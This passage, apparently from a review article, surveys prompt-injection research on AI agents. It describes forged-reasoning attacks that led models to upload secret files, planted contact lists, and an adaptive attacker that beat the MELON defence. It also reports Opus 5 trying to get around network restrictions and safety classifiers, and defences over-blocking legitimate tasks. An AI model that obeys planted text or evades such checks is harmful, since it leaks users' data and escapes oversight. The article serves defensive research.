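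Training has evidently made injection much harder in the situations these tests cover. How far the improvement extends to new attacks depends on what the models have learned. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might resist a planted request to upload a secret file. It might identify the text as tool output and ignore any command in it, whatever the wording, or it might match the request to a type of attack seen in training. Only the first should work reliably against new kinds of attack.

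### Forged reasoning

To find out which of these a model relies on, Ye and colleagues designed an attack that should succeed only if the model misidentifies the source of a text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer and then act on it. In the attack, another language model forges reasoning in the target's style, and the forgery is placed in a user's message or a web page. A model that identified the forgery as outside text would have no reason to trust it.

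The researchers first tested forged reasoning on six OpenAI models, using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. The bare requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0 to 4 percent of the time, while forged reasoning succeeded about 60 percent of the time on average. Its success rate exceeded 80 percent for o4-mini and two open-weight models, and ranged from 17 to 52 percent for three versions of GPT-5. A language model judged whether each answer contained the harmful information, so these successes are jailbreaks that involved no tool calls.

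A second experiment is closer to the office agent. The agent could run commands on a computer that held a file of secrets, and the user asked it to summarize a web page. The researchers used 100 Wikipedia pages, each planted with a command to upload the file. With the command alone, the agent tried to upload the file, successfully or not, in 0 to 2 percent of cases, except on the smallest open-weight model, where it tried in 26 percent. When forged reasoning accompanied the same command, the rate rose to between 56 and 70 percent. The researchers tried each attack once and didn't refine it after a failure, so a patient attacker might do better.

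Two variations on the jailbreak test show that the success of forged reasoning depended much more on its style than on the quality of its argument. In the first, forgeries that gave absurd grounds for complying, such as the user having a lucky coin, succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for those with plausible grounds. In the second, a language model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the phrasing typical of the target model's reasoning, and the success rate fell from 61 percent to 10 percent.

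### What a role probe measures

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token t it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state h_t. A role probe takes this list and estimates the probability that the model is representing the token as belonging to a given role:

P(role | h_t)

The roles are system prompt, user, model reasoning, model answer and tool output. The training passages differed only in their role markers, so a probe could learn only the effect of a marker inside the model. The researchers could then apply the probe to text written in the style of one role but marked as another.

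The researchers began with a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers in place, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. When they removed all the markers, the figure was 83 percent. When they put the entire conversation inside user markers, it was 85 percent, and the probe assigned only a 2 percent probability that the reasoning came from the user.

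Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 real conversations and four models, this time placing users' messages inside the marker for tool output, where a command planted in an email or web page would appear. The probes still gave the text a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text, and never more than a 20 percent probability of being tool output. They conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. This is slightly too strong, because the marker had some effect, though the wording had far more.

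The probes also predicted which attacks would work. The researchers scored the planted text before the model began its response, so the response could not affect the score. Among 626 jailbreak attempts, half with the original forgeries and half with the rewritten ones, attacks succeeded 9 percent of the time in the group whose planted text scored least like reasoning and 90 percent of the time in the group whose text scored most like it.

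In the 1,000 attempts to extract a private file, the researchers framed one fixed request in 212 ways. A request's user score, the probability that it was user text, similarly predicted success. Frames stating that the text came from the user made up 24 percent of all frames but all of the top 5 percent by user score. Such a statement, which anyone can write, thus had much the same internal effect as the marker that only the developer's software can add.

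A frame that raises the user score could also make a request more persuasive in some other way, so the prediction alone doesn't prove that misidentified roles cause the failures. The rewritten forgeries are better evidence of a cause because they changed the style but kept the argument. The evidence is also limited because GPT-5 and o4-mini date from 2025 and the probes require access to a model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for the leading commercial systems. However, the attack also worked on models from three other developers, with success rates of 74 to 92 percent.

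### What this means for training as a remedy

The study explains how a model can do very well on a benchmark and still fail against an unfamiliar attack. A model that has learned to recognize common attacks will reject them and score better, even if its internal representation of sources is as unreliable as before. Ye and colleagues expect further safety training to teach models to flag forged reasoning, as they learned to flag earlier jailbreaks, but argue that this would leave the underlying weakness in place for the next attack. Low attack success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark are consistent with this account, but also with newer models having become better at identifying sources. Distinguishing the two explanations would require examining those models' internals or testing them with new kinds of attacks.

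Learning to recognize attacks can also make a model less useful, which weakens the claim that training doesn't reduce usefulness. If a model can't tell forged reasoning from its own, it can resist forgeries only by treating all text that resembles reasoning as unreliable, including text it has just written. If it resists data theft by treating uploads as suspicious, it must also treat uploads the user wants as suspicious. Ye and colleagues point out that this shifts control from the user to the model's judgement of what looks dangerous.

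Training could still be a remedy, but this evidence suggests that developers should train models to represent sources correctly and check the result with probes as well as attacks. Some researchers already attach a signal about the source to each token's internal representation, where the author of a web page can't change it. Training on examples alone is less certain to succeed. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to separate roles learned to rely on a passage's position instead. Their own probes found a related effect in long system prompts, where later tokens registered less and less as system text, and repeating the system marker did not help. A developer who puts a policy only in the prompt therefore can't assume that the model will treat all of it as policy.

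### Who is speaking and what they have allowed

Suppose training succeeded and a model identified the source of every passage without error. It would still need a separate ability, which is to judge whether the user's wishes cover a particular act. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* writes this second question as

Permitted_U(c_t | X_{<t})

where U is the user's request, c_t is the tool call proposed at step t, and X_{<t} is the legitimate execution of the task before that step. The answer depends on the call and the request together. A source label belongs to a passage of text, and in the Q3 request Alice's address and the outside address have the same one, since both come from tool results.

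Separating instructions from facts doesn't always show whether a model should act on a tool result. A supporter of the instruction hierarchy could argue that it ranks only instructions, so a model that never obeys tool results will still use the directory entry, which is a fact, and ignore the audit note, which is a demand. This works for the note as written. It fails for the planted contact list that labels an outside address as the one for audit copies, because the list contains no instruction to ignore. It also fails for the login code, because the website gives an instruction that the agent should follow. In both cases the model has to check what the user asked for, because knowing that the text came from a tool isn't enough.

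The two abilities can also fail separately. In one transcript from Ye and colleagues' experiment, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands, and the model first reasoned that uploading secrets was not allowed. It then adopted the forged reasoning and uploaded the file. The model had judged the permission correctly, but an error about the source overrode that judgement. A model can also know whom it is working for and still exceed what that person allowed. This happened during Anthropic's internal use of Opus 5, when monitoring caught the model trying to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers and, more rarely, trying to gain improper access to a service. Anthropic puts these cases at fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions and reports that the model was trying to finish the user's task.

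The published training methods mainly teach models to identify the source of an instruction. In StruQ and SecAlign, the correct response to an instruction in the data is always to ignore it, so a model can get a perfect score without judging what the user's request covers. The instruction hierarchy comes closer to addressing permission, since the model must judge whether a lower-level instruction fits the higher-level ones. But because its rule is never to obey instructions in tool results, the model doesn't have to make that judgment about the text that agents read most.

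Training a model to judge the limits of a task would need different examples, such as pairs with identical files but different requests, one to send the report to Alice and the other to send it to the company's auditors. Developers may already train on such pairs without saying so publicly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that the model is much less likely than other recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given, and lists its resistance to prompt injection as a separate improvement. A good score on injection tests is weak evidence that a model can judge the limits of a task, because most of those tests plant a command that no sensible reading of the user's request would cover.

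## The view that the origin of an action should decide

A model can misjudge who wrote a passage, but the software around it can track where the passage came from. In the Q3 request, that software ran the drive search and passed the result to the model, so it can record that the project note came from a file and the request came from the user, without interpreting either text. A rule against emailing addresses found in drive files would then block the outside copy, regardless of the attacker's wording.

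The strongest argument for judging an action by its origin is that forged reasoning can change how a model represents a passage but can't change a record of origin kept outside the model. Even a well-trained model may be misled by one email in many, while a correctly enforced rule treats every email the same way. A company can also apply such a rule to a model it rents. The rule guarantees protection only if the record is accurate and the rule covers the case.

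The "origin" of an action can mean the source of its data or the cause of the action. Some researchers trace the values in a tool call back to their sources, while others test which part of the agent's input led the model to propose the call.

### Following the data

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a point of comparison for several later defences. It divides the work between two models. A trusted planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program, for example to find the Q3 report, look up Alice, and send her the report. A quarantined reader extracts details from files and emails but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tags each value with its source, and checks the tags against a policy before a tool runs.

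The project note can't add a step to this program, because the planner never receives the note, but planted text could still corrupt a value the program uses. If a planted contact list gives an outsider's address as Alice's, the program looks up Alice as planned and gets the wrong address. The tag shows which source supplied the address, but only a policy can determine whether that source may supply a recipient's address. The design by Debenedetti and colleagues requires such policies.

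Planning in advance also makes an agent less flexible. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) objects that CaMeL's planner decides blindly because it can't change the plan after the agent reads something unexpected.

An agent that plans as it goes is harder to protect, because any text the model has read could have influenced its next call. If one untrusted passage makes everything after it untrusted, the agent soon can't send an email without a warning. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by hiding text. Each passage carries a label marking it as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. Before each step, a screener selects the passages the step needs. The screener is either a second language model or a classifier trained on attention scores, which estimate how strongly an output depends on each part of the input. RTBAS combines the labels of the selected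 passages into the most restrictive one and hides every passage with a stricter label before the model proposes a call. If the tool's policy doesn't accept the combined label, the user must confirm the call.

The order of these steps protects the agent even if the screener makes a mistake. If the screener leaves out the project note, RTBAS hides it from the model, which then can't follow it. If the screener selects the note, RTBAS treats the whole step as untrusted and asks the user before sending the email. A mistake can leave the task unfinished or lead to an unnecessary question, but the agent can't send the report to the outsider without the user noticing.

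Asking about the whole email also delays the part the user requested. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore present a system called PACT, which attaches source rules to individual tool-call arguments. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page has to determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient.

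Fan and colleagues prove that a rule applied to the whole call can't make this distinction. Suppose the rule blocks an email if any argument comes from an untrusted source. The body of the legitimate email comes from the web page, and in an attack the recipient does too. Both emails contain an untrusted argument, so the rule blocks both. A rule that tolerates untrusted arguments allows both.

PACT gives every argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content. It also ranks sources in four levels of trust, from trusted constants through the user's words and ordinary tool output down to external text. A value v may fill an argument if

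τ(v) ≥ τ_min and O(v) ∩ F = ∅

Here τ(v) is the value's level of trust, τ_min is the minimum for the argument, O(v) is the set of sources that contributed to the value, and F is the set of forbidden sources. PACT can attach further conditions to particular values. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps the sources of both and takes the lower of their levels of trust. An attacker therefore can't raise an address's level of trust by having the agent copy it into a calendar entry and read it back.

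In the Q3 request, suppose the rules for the email tool treat both the recipient and the copy field as targets, and require their values to come from a source trusted at least as much as the user's own words. The outside address comes from a file, which PACT treats as external by default, so PACT blocks the call. It would also block the address from the planted contact list. But Alice's address came from a tool as well, so PACT blocks the email the user wanted unless someone has declared the staff directory a trusted source or approved a procedure that certifies its entries as recipients.

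### Testing what drives a call

Influence tests run a small experiment on the agent before a call goes ahead. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a hijacked agent's next action depends very little on what its user asked for. MELON therefore runs the model twice at each step, once with the user's request and once with a neutral task in its place, such as summarizing the text the tools returned and carrying out any instructions in it. Both runs include everything the tools returned. If they produce similar calls, that text can produce the call without the user's request, so MELON stops the agent.

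The two runs may reach the planted task at different times, so MELON stores every call from the masked run and compares each new call with all of them. It converts the calls into vectors and raises an alarm if their similarity exceeds 0.8. For emails, it compares the recipients and ignores the text. The audit note would probably lead the masked run to email the outside address. A contact list that only labels the address might lead the masked run to do nothing, and MELON would then have no call to match.

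AttriGuard reverses the experiment by keeping the user's request and weakening the outside text. An auxiliary model turns structured data into prose and commands into descriptions of what the text recommends. A stricter setting also plays down the reasons the text gives for acting. The agent's model then chooses its next call again, with the same past actions and the rewritten observations. AttriGuard allows a call that appears in both runs. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the call fits the user's task. AttriGuard blocks any call that fails this test and reminds the agent to continue with the user's task.

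He and colleagues call the quantity they would ideally measure the control effect of the outside text on a call c:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

In this formula, p(c) is the probability of the call given the original text, and p₀(c) is its probability if the text supplied facts but no longer steered the agent. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks only whether the agent still makes the call when the text no longer steers it.

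Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, do calculate probabilities, using a smaller open model as a stand-in for the agent's own. The support that a piece of input X gives a proposed call Y is

Δ_X = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|

where C is everything the model has received and |Y| is the length of the call in tokens. CausalArmor computes this for the user's request (Δ_U) and for each tool result (Δ_S). It raises an alarm if Δ_U − Δ_S is below a margin τ. The default margin is zero, so the alarm sounds when a tool result supports the call more than the request does. CausalArmor runs the test only for privileged actions, such as sending or writing, and ignores searches.

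The scores below are invented to illustrate the calculation for the Q3 request. Each score is an average log-probability per token, and a score closer to zero means the call is more likely.

| Invented scores | Email to Alice only | Email to Alice with the outside copy |
|---|---|---|
| Score with all input present | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Score without the user's request | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Support from the request | 0.9 | 0.4 |
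| Score without the drive search | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Support from the drive search | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Request minus drive search | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Alarm at a margin of zero | No | Yes |

The drive search returned both the note and the report's file identifier, which the model can't guess. Removing the search could therefore lower the harmless email's score by much more than 0.6. If the search's support came to 1.0, it would exceed the request's 0.9, and CausalArmor would raise an alarm about an email the user wanted. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) is about false alarms over legitimate tool use.

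In CausalArmor, a false alarm need not end the task. Another model removes instructions from the suspect text and keeps the facts. CausalArmor also hides the agent's earlier reasoning, which may already reflect the planted request, and the agent then chooses its call again. The file identifier should remain after this cleaning, but a false label in a contact list might remain too, since it looks like a fact.

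*ARGUS* (2026), which Qin and colleagues use as a baseline alongside MELON, combines records of sources with records of influence. It builds a graph linking the user's prompt, the agent's actions and the texts those actions returned, and extracts three fixed conditions from the user's request. These conditions can't settle details that the agent has to find along the way, such as Alice's address, so ARGUS also checks what evidence supports each tool-call argument. It treats an argument it can't ground as resting on anomalous evidence. In one example, a planted text cites a compliance policy that nothing earlier in the graph supports, much like the audit rule in the project note.

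### What the first tests found

Most of these teams tested their defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark Debenedetti and colleagues published before CaMeL. Its agents handle banking, travel, office work and workplace chat on Slack, and some of their tool results contain planted instructions. CausalArmor's row comes from DoomArena, in which an attacker plants text in a shop's product catalogue. CaMeL's figures come from a rival team. Because the teams used different models, attacks and benchmark versions, each row is best read as a comparison between the defended and undefended agent.

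| Defence | Agent's model | Attack success without and with the defence | Benign utility without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as run by He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9%, 0% | 57.6%, 38.0% |
| RTBAS | GPT-4o | No attack that violated the policy succeeded | 7.4% or 10% lower, depending on the screener |
| PACT | GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 27, 0 of 27 | 59.8%, 46.4% |
| MELON | GPT-4o | 16.1%, 0.2% | 80.4%, 68.0% |
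| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9%, 0% | 57.6%, 67.4% |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5%, 0% | 59.8%, 54.4% |
| CausalArmor | Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9%, 3.7% | 73.6%, 71.0% |

The attack figures for MELON and AttriGuard count completed attacks, not attempts.

PACT's perfect score is based on few cases. The five undefended models resisted 24 to 26 of the 27 attack tasks, and zero successes in 27 independent attempts is compatible with a true attack success rate as high as about 10 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The comparison with CaMeL is more informative. On the three models that Fan and colleagues call the strongest, PACT completed 38 to 46 percent of harmless tasks and CaMeL completed 29 to 31 percent, and no attack succeeded against either.

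Fan and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that CaMeL evaluates whole calls. This is doubtful as a general explanation, because CaMeL tags individual values and a policy could check the recipient's tag alone. CaMeL's fixed plans may explain part of the difference.

PACT's results also weaken the claim that software can record sources without judging meaning. When a model paraphrases a passage or builds an argument from several texts, the software has to work out which sources contributed. PACT looks for exact matches, then applies rules of thumb, and gives the remaining cases to a language model. On 20 real tools, this process identified sources correctly 77.4 percent of the time and roles 87.1 percent of the time. PACT made no errors in 17 test scenarios where the researchers supplied the correct sources. Its formal guarantee also assumes correct sources, which a company that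 installs PACT won't have supplied to it.

RTBAS's result depends on its labels too. Zhong and colleagues report one case in which RTBAS did not track possible planted instructions because they were in text the user had written, which carried a trusted label. Benign utility fell most in the Slack tasks, where the agent completed only 22 or 33 percent, depending on the screener. Many of these tasks require the agent to act on web pages, which Zhong and colleagues consider inherently unsafe without the user's consent. Their test skipped every call that needed confirmation. The agent could finish more tasks if a user approved such calls, but the user would have to answer more questions.

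MELON raised a false alarm in nine of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks with GPT-4o. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real risks rather than errors. They also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. Almost three quarters of these fall outside authority confusion because the attacker reached the goal through the agent's answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

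In the hardest test, He and colleagues gave an automated attacker a description of each defence and feedback on which calls the defence had blocked, then allowed 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacker succeeded against MELON in 82 percent of the cases, although the standard attacks had all failed. MELON relies on planted text having the same effect when the user's task is absent, and an attacker who knows this can try to write text whose effect depends on that task. Against AttriGuard, the attacker succeeded in four cases with Gemini and six with Llama, and raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no further successes with Gemini.

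All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker needed only to hint that the site had more information. An agent might reasonably follow such a hint to help its user, so it still proposed the visit after AttriGuard had weakened the text.

He and colleagues made two choices that favour their own system. They used stricter rewriting in the adaptive test than when measuring benign utility, though a separate experiment with GPT-4.1-mini suggests that the stricter setting lowers utility by only about three percentage points. They also removed 62 of 944 attack cases as outside AttriGuard's scope, including cases in which the user lets an external document decide what the agent should do.

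CausalArmor was also tested against an adaptive attacker, though a more limited one. DoomArena's attacker is a language model that adjusts the planted text to the conversation but does not study the guard. On AgentDojo, where the attacks were fixed, they succeeded 0.29 percent of the time on average across three models, and 1.75 percent when Kim and colleagues left the agent's earlier reasoning in place. They warn that an attacker could spread a request over several texts so that none of them outweighs the user's request, and they advise against using CausalArmor as the only defence.

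The extra computation these defences need varies widely. In He and colleagues' measurements with Gemini, a task took 11 seconds without a defence, 32 with AttriGuard and 165 with CaMeL. MELON roughly doubles the cost of model calls, and CausalArmor made harmless DoomArena tasks take 38 percent longer.

### What the methods leave to a policy

If the labels are right, CaMeL, RTBAS and PACT can all guarantee that a value from a forbidden source won't be used as a protected argument in a tool call without the user's consent. None can derive the list of forbidden sources from the data. RTBAS assumes that the developer supplies the labels and writes the policy with the user, and it describes labelling as an open problem. PACT can save work by drafting its rules from the names and descriptions of tools, but a tool's description doesn't show whether a particular company trusts its staff directory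 as a source of recipients for confidential reports.

PACT's guarantee also does not cover two kinds of attack. In one, planted text leads the agent to choose a dangerous tool whose arguments all come from trusted sources. The other does harm through content that the rules allow, such as a false statement in the body of an email.

The influence tests have weaker guarantees, even when their designers provide proofs. MELON's paper derives a bound on errors that shrinks exponentially as the number of masked runs grows. The bound assumes that errors are independent across runs, but runs of one model on the same planted text are likely to fail together. Kim and colleagues prove that the risk of a malicious action is small if the model prefers the right action in a clean context and the cleaning step works, but an attacker would try to make the cleaning step fail.

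These tests need fewer rules about sources, but they still leave some decisions to someone else. Someone must list the privileged tools for CausalArmor and decide how AttriGuard should handle users who hand control to a document. He and colleagues acknowledge that if a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, a causal test can't establish whether the list is genuine.

AttriGuard also depends on a judgement about permission in normal use. He and colleagues define a suspicious call as one that needs more influence from outside text than the user's task warrants. When the arguments differ between the two runs, the judge model must compare the proposed call with that task. Its verdict therefore depends on what the user asked for, which can't be determined from a record of where the arguments came from.

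## The view that the user's task must authorize each action

AttriGuard compares a call with the user's task only when its two runs produce different arguments. Qin and colleagues want software to make that comparison for every action with a side effect. Content may inform the agent, but only the user's task, a protected policy or explicit consent can permit a side effect, so the check should happen after the agent proposes an action and before the action runs.

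The outside copy is wrong because the user never asked for it, and such a check tests for that directly, without having to recognize an attack. It would reject the address from the planted contact list, which a filter for instructions can miss, and the legal team's address, which a rule about sources would accept. The agent could still use the emailed login code, because the user asked it to log in.

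The timing matters because the report's identifier and Alice's address become known only during the task. Surapani and colleagues warn that approving a whole tool or account in advance authorizes a sequence of calls nobody has seen. Permission systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft can establish that an agent may use an email service, but not that a particular email belongs to a particular user's task. The software has the exact recipients and attachment just before the call runs, when it can still stop the email.

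A check outside the model can also block an unauthorized action when the model misjudges a request. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tests a gate that runs privileged calls, such as deletions, only with a token that covers the target. In a scenario without tokens, models attempted 123 privileged calls and the gate ran none. When the token covered a different target, models made 31 attempts in 36 trials, and none ran. When it covered the right target, an authorized deletion ran in 31 of 42 trials. But the gate protects only the tools on its list. Three calls named an unlisted code-execution tool, and they did nothing only because the test environment returned a dummy result.

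### How AIRGuard checks a call

A token for one folder is easy to compare with a file path. Most office tasks need a fuller description of what the user has permitted, and Qin and colleagues built AIRGuard to keep one. Different agents have different names for similar tools, so AIRGuard first rewrites each proposed call in a common form:

ā = (κ, y, e, s)

The target y and expected effect e are the same as in the definition of authority confusion. The capability κ replaces the action type with a label from a fixed list, such as reading, writing or executing. The influencing resource s is the text or file that most directly led the agent to propose the action. AIRGuard evaluates the expected effect rather than the agent's stated reason, so calling the outside copy an audit step doesn't help it pass.

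AIRGuard keeps a separate record of what the agent may do:

α = (issuer, subject, scope, ttl, A, G)

The issuer is whoever granted the authority, and the subject is the agent or session that holds it. The scope lists the targets the authority covers. The lifetime, ttl, can run for a number of steps, until a deadline or until the task ends. A is the set of allowed capabilities, and G is the default response to an action that the record doesn't cover.

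The issuer must be a trusted source of authority, such as the user or the company's policy. If a tool result could fill this field, anyone able to edit a file on the company drive could authorize the agent's actions. AIRGuard also labels how far it trusts each source and target, but a trusted source is not automatically an issuer. For example, a well-known software package may be safe to run but have no authority to approve an email. AIRGuard can also derive a narrower record for a single step, such as one that allows only searching while the agent looks for the report. A step's record can never allow more than the task's record.

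The coverage test then asks whether the record and the trust labels, written ρ, cover the proposed action:

Covered(ā, α, ρ)

An action that fails this test can't take the routine path, but even one that passes may still be dangerous, because whether a capability is harmful depends on the setting. AIRGuard therefore estimates the risk level q of sensitive actions as low, ambiguous or high. The estimate depends on whether the task needs the action's effect, whether the action resembles known attacks and whether its apparent authority comes from a trusted issuer. Before a helper script runs, for example, AIRGuard may inspect it for code that reads passwords or contacts an outside server.

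The risk estimate can only make the response stricter. Even if the simulator finds nothing suspicious about the outside copy, the copy still lacks permission. Otherwise, an attacker could get permission just by making an action look harmless.

AIRGuard can respond to an action in seven ways: allow it, allow it and record it for audit, ask the user, inspect it, run it in a sandbox (an isolated environment), quarantine it, or block it. Qin and colleagues chose a graded scale so that the guard does not have to treat every doubtful action as either harmless or forbidden.

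Some attacks consist of steps that each look acceptable alone. AIRGuard therefore records every action in a ledger, along with its record of authority, trust labels, risk level, response and observed effect. It becomes stricter when the sequence matches a known pattern, such as reading a secret and then contacting a server, or writing a script and then running it. In the Q3 task, planted text might first lead the agent to add the outside address to a mailing list and later to email the list. The ledger would still contain the first step when the agent proposed the second.

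### The record for the Q3 request

The entries below are an illustration, since Qin and colleagues don't work through this request.

| Field | Entry for "find the Q3 report and email it to Alice" |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The user |
| Subject | The office agent, in this session |
| Scope | The company drive and staff directory for reading, and the Q3 report and Alice's address for sending |
| Lifetime | Until the task ends |
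| Allowed capabilities | Search, read, send |
| Default response | Ask the user |

AIRGuard would compare the two possible emails with this record as follows.

| | Email to Alice only | Email to Alice with the outside copy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Send | Send |
| Target | Alice's address | Alice's address and the outside address |
| Expected effect | Alice receives the report | Alice receives the report, and a copy leaves the company |
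| Influencing resource | The user's request | The project note |
| Is the capability allowed? | Yes | Yes |
| Is every target in scope? | Yes | No |
| Response | Allow or audit | Ask the user, or something stricter if the risk is high |

The capability is the same in both columns, so the result depends on the target. The outside address fails because no valid issuer put it in the scope. If the company really had an audit rule, the protected policy could issue a second grant covering the audit address, and the copy would pass. Without that grant, the copy would fail even if AIRGuard misidentified the influencing resource and attributed the copy to the user's request, because the address would still be missing from the scope.

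The hard part is filling in the scope, because the user gave Alice's name but not her address. The system has to use the directory entry to identify her without treating that entry as authorization. AIRGuard's formulas don't specify how to do this. If the scope covers any recipient, the guard will allow the outside copy, but if it covers only addresses the user typed, the guard will block the email to Alice.

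### Tests on AgentTrap and DTAP-150

Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on two benchmarks. The first is *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which four of AIRGuard's five authors helped build. It concerns skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and templates that users install to teach an agent a procedure. In each of its 91 malicious tasks, the user makes an ordinary request and the attack is hidden in the skill the agent uses. Ten of these tasks use unsafe skills found on ClawHub, a public marketplace. For the other 81, the researchers inserted attacks into popular harmless skills. Another 50 harmless tasks use similar skills without an attack.

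Zhuang and colleagues ran the tasks in isolated environments with fake credentials. They decided in advance what evidence would count as success, and a language model judged the cases that file changes and network records couldn't settle. The attacks cover 16 kinds of harm in a deliberately balanced mix, so the success rates don't estimate how often agents meet such skills in practice.

DTAP-150 has 150 tasks in code, file management, finance, law and telecommunications, taken from the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which simulates 50 working environments. Fifty tasks are harmless, 50 contain direct attacks and 50 contain indirect ones. A direct attack is normally in the user's own message, so half the malicious tasks probably don't test authority confusion.

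Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, followed by benign utility.

| Benchmark and model | No defence | ARGUS | MELON | AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9%, 88.0% | 3.3%, 81.5% | 11.0%, 86.0% | 3.3%, 84.0% |
| AgentTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3%, 88.0% | 5.5%, 88.0% | 25.3%, 92.0% | 5.5%, 84.0% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2%, 94.0% | 22.0%, 91.5% | 18.7%, 96.0% | 8.8%, 90.0% |
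| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7%, 94.0% | 25.3%, 91.7% | 26.4%, 94.0% | 9.9%, 94.0% |
| DTAP-150, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0%, 94.0% | 4.0%, 52.0% | 5.0%, 42.0% | 6.0%, 76.0% |
| DTAP-150, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0%, 90.0% | 1.0%, 56.0% | 7.0%, 42.0% | 1.0%, 72.0% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | 22.0%, 86.0% | 7.0%, 60.0% | 5.0%, 52.0% | 4.0%, 75.0% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.3-codex | 27.0%, 90.0% | 4.0%, 60.0% | 6.0%, 50.0% | 3.0%, 78.0% |

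With Sonnet 4.6 on AgentTrap, AIRGuard reduced successful attacks from 33 to 5. Five successes in 91 cases give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 12 percent for the true rate. ARGUS matched AIRGuard against attacks on both Claude models, and with Sonnet the agent completed slightly more harmless tasks under ARGUS. AIRGuard's clearest advantage is on DTAP-150, where all three defences stopped most attacks on three of the four models, but the agent could do much more work under AIRGuard than under the other two. Qin and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knew how AIRGuard worked and could revise the attack.

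AgentTrap attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 20 and 17 times with the rival defences, ARGUS and MELON respectively, but only 12 times with no defence. Differences this small could be due to chance. The undefended figure is also surprisingly low, since Zhuang and colleagues recorded 43 successes for the same model with a minimal set of tools and 64 inside OpenAI's Codex program. They found that the surrounding software changes how far an agent gets into a malicious procedure. With Sonnet 4.6, attacks succeeded 17 times with the minimal tools and 33 times inside Anthropic's Claude Code. An undefended agent may therefore avoid an attack only because it never reaches the harmful step, while a defended one may get further.

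Some of the recorded failures of rival defenses are also doubtful. In one case that Qin and colleagues describe, the agent running with ARGUS identified the planted instructions, refused them and called no tools, but the attack was still logged as successful. In the same case studies, MELON has an alarm threshold of 0.65, while its designers used 0.8. A lower threshold causes more false alarms, which may explain part of MELON's low utility on DTAP-150.

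The ablation gives better evidence for enforcement because it compares two uses of the same policy. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, attacks succeeded 22 percent of the time without a defence. The rate fell to 17 percent when the researchers put AIRGuard's policy in the prompt and left the model to follow it, and to 4 percent when AIRGuard enforced the policy. The fall from 22 to 17 percent is only five attacks in 100 and could be chance, but the fall from 17 to 4 percent is probably too large to be.

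Enforcement also lowered benign utility from 86 to 75 percent, while putting the policy in the prompt had left it unchanged. Part of the loss came from over-blocking, in which the agent refused a legitimate request or mistook harmless behaviour for an attack. A language model classified 6 percent of harmless tasks as over-blocked with GPT-5.4-mini and 18 percent with each Claude model. With Sonnet 4.6, ARGUS over-blocked only 6 percent of tasks, although it completed fewer of them overall. The figures need some caution, because 75 percent of 50 tasks is not a whole number. The researchers may have averaged several runs, given partial credit or left some tasks out.

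### Refused reads and missed attacks

In the case studies, AIRGuard sometimes stopped an attack by blocking ordinary work. In the supplier-ranking case, it refused the agent's first call, to read the vendor list. The agent read seven other files but never produced a ranking. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the refused read disrupted the attack, so AIRGuard did not have to detect the false information.

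In another case, a packaging script would have removed safety instructions from one of the agent's configuration files. Qin and colleagues write in their summary that AIRGuard blocked the script because the agent had no authority to execute code. According to the detailed log, however, AIRGuard blocked only an attempt to read the workspace folder, and the agent then didn't run the script. In a third case, the agent gave up on editing a presentation after two refused reads. The log records AIRGuard's decision on these reads as "inspect", which is meant to be milder than blocking, but the agent received nothing, so the effect was the same.

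The attack success rate can therefore be low even if the agent failed to do what its user wanted on some tasks. AgentTrap was designed to separate such cases. Zhuang and colleagues label an agent that explicitly refuses an attack differently from one that never reaches it, so that the agent gets no credit for luck. Qin and colleagues' main results combine all outcomes other than a successful attack.

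Qin and colleagues examined the attacks that got through on the two GPT models, eight on GPT-5.4-mini and nine on GPT-5.3-codex. AIRGuard failed to recognize the decisive action as risky in five of the eight and six of the nine. It should have rejected any action that the record clearly didn't cover, whether or not the action looked risky. These failures suggest that the records were often too broad to exclude the attacker's action, which left the decision to the risk estimate. Qin and colleagues list narrower task authority and more consistent use of the risk simulation among the improvements still needed.

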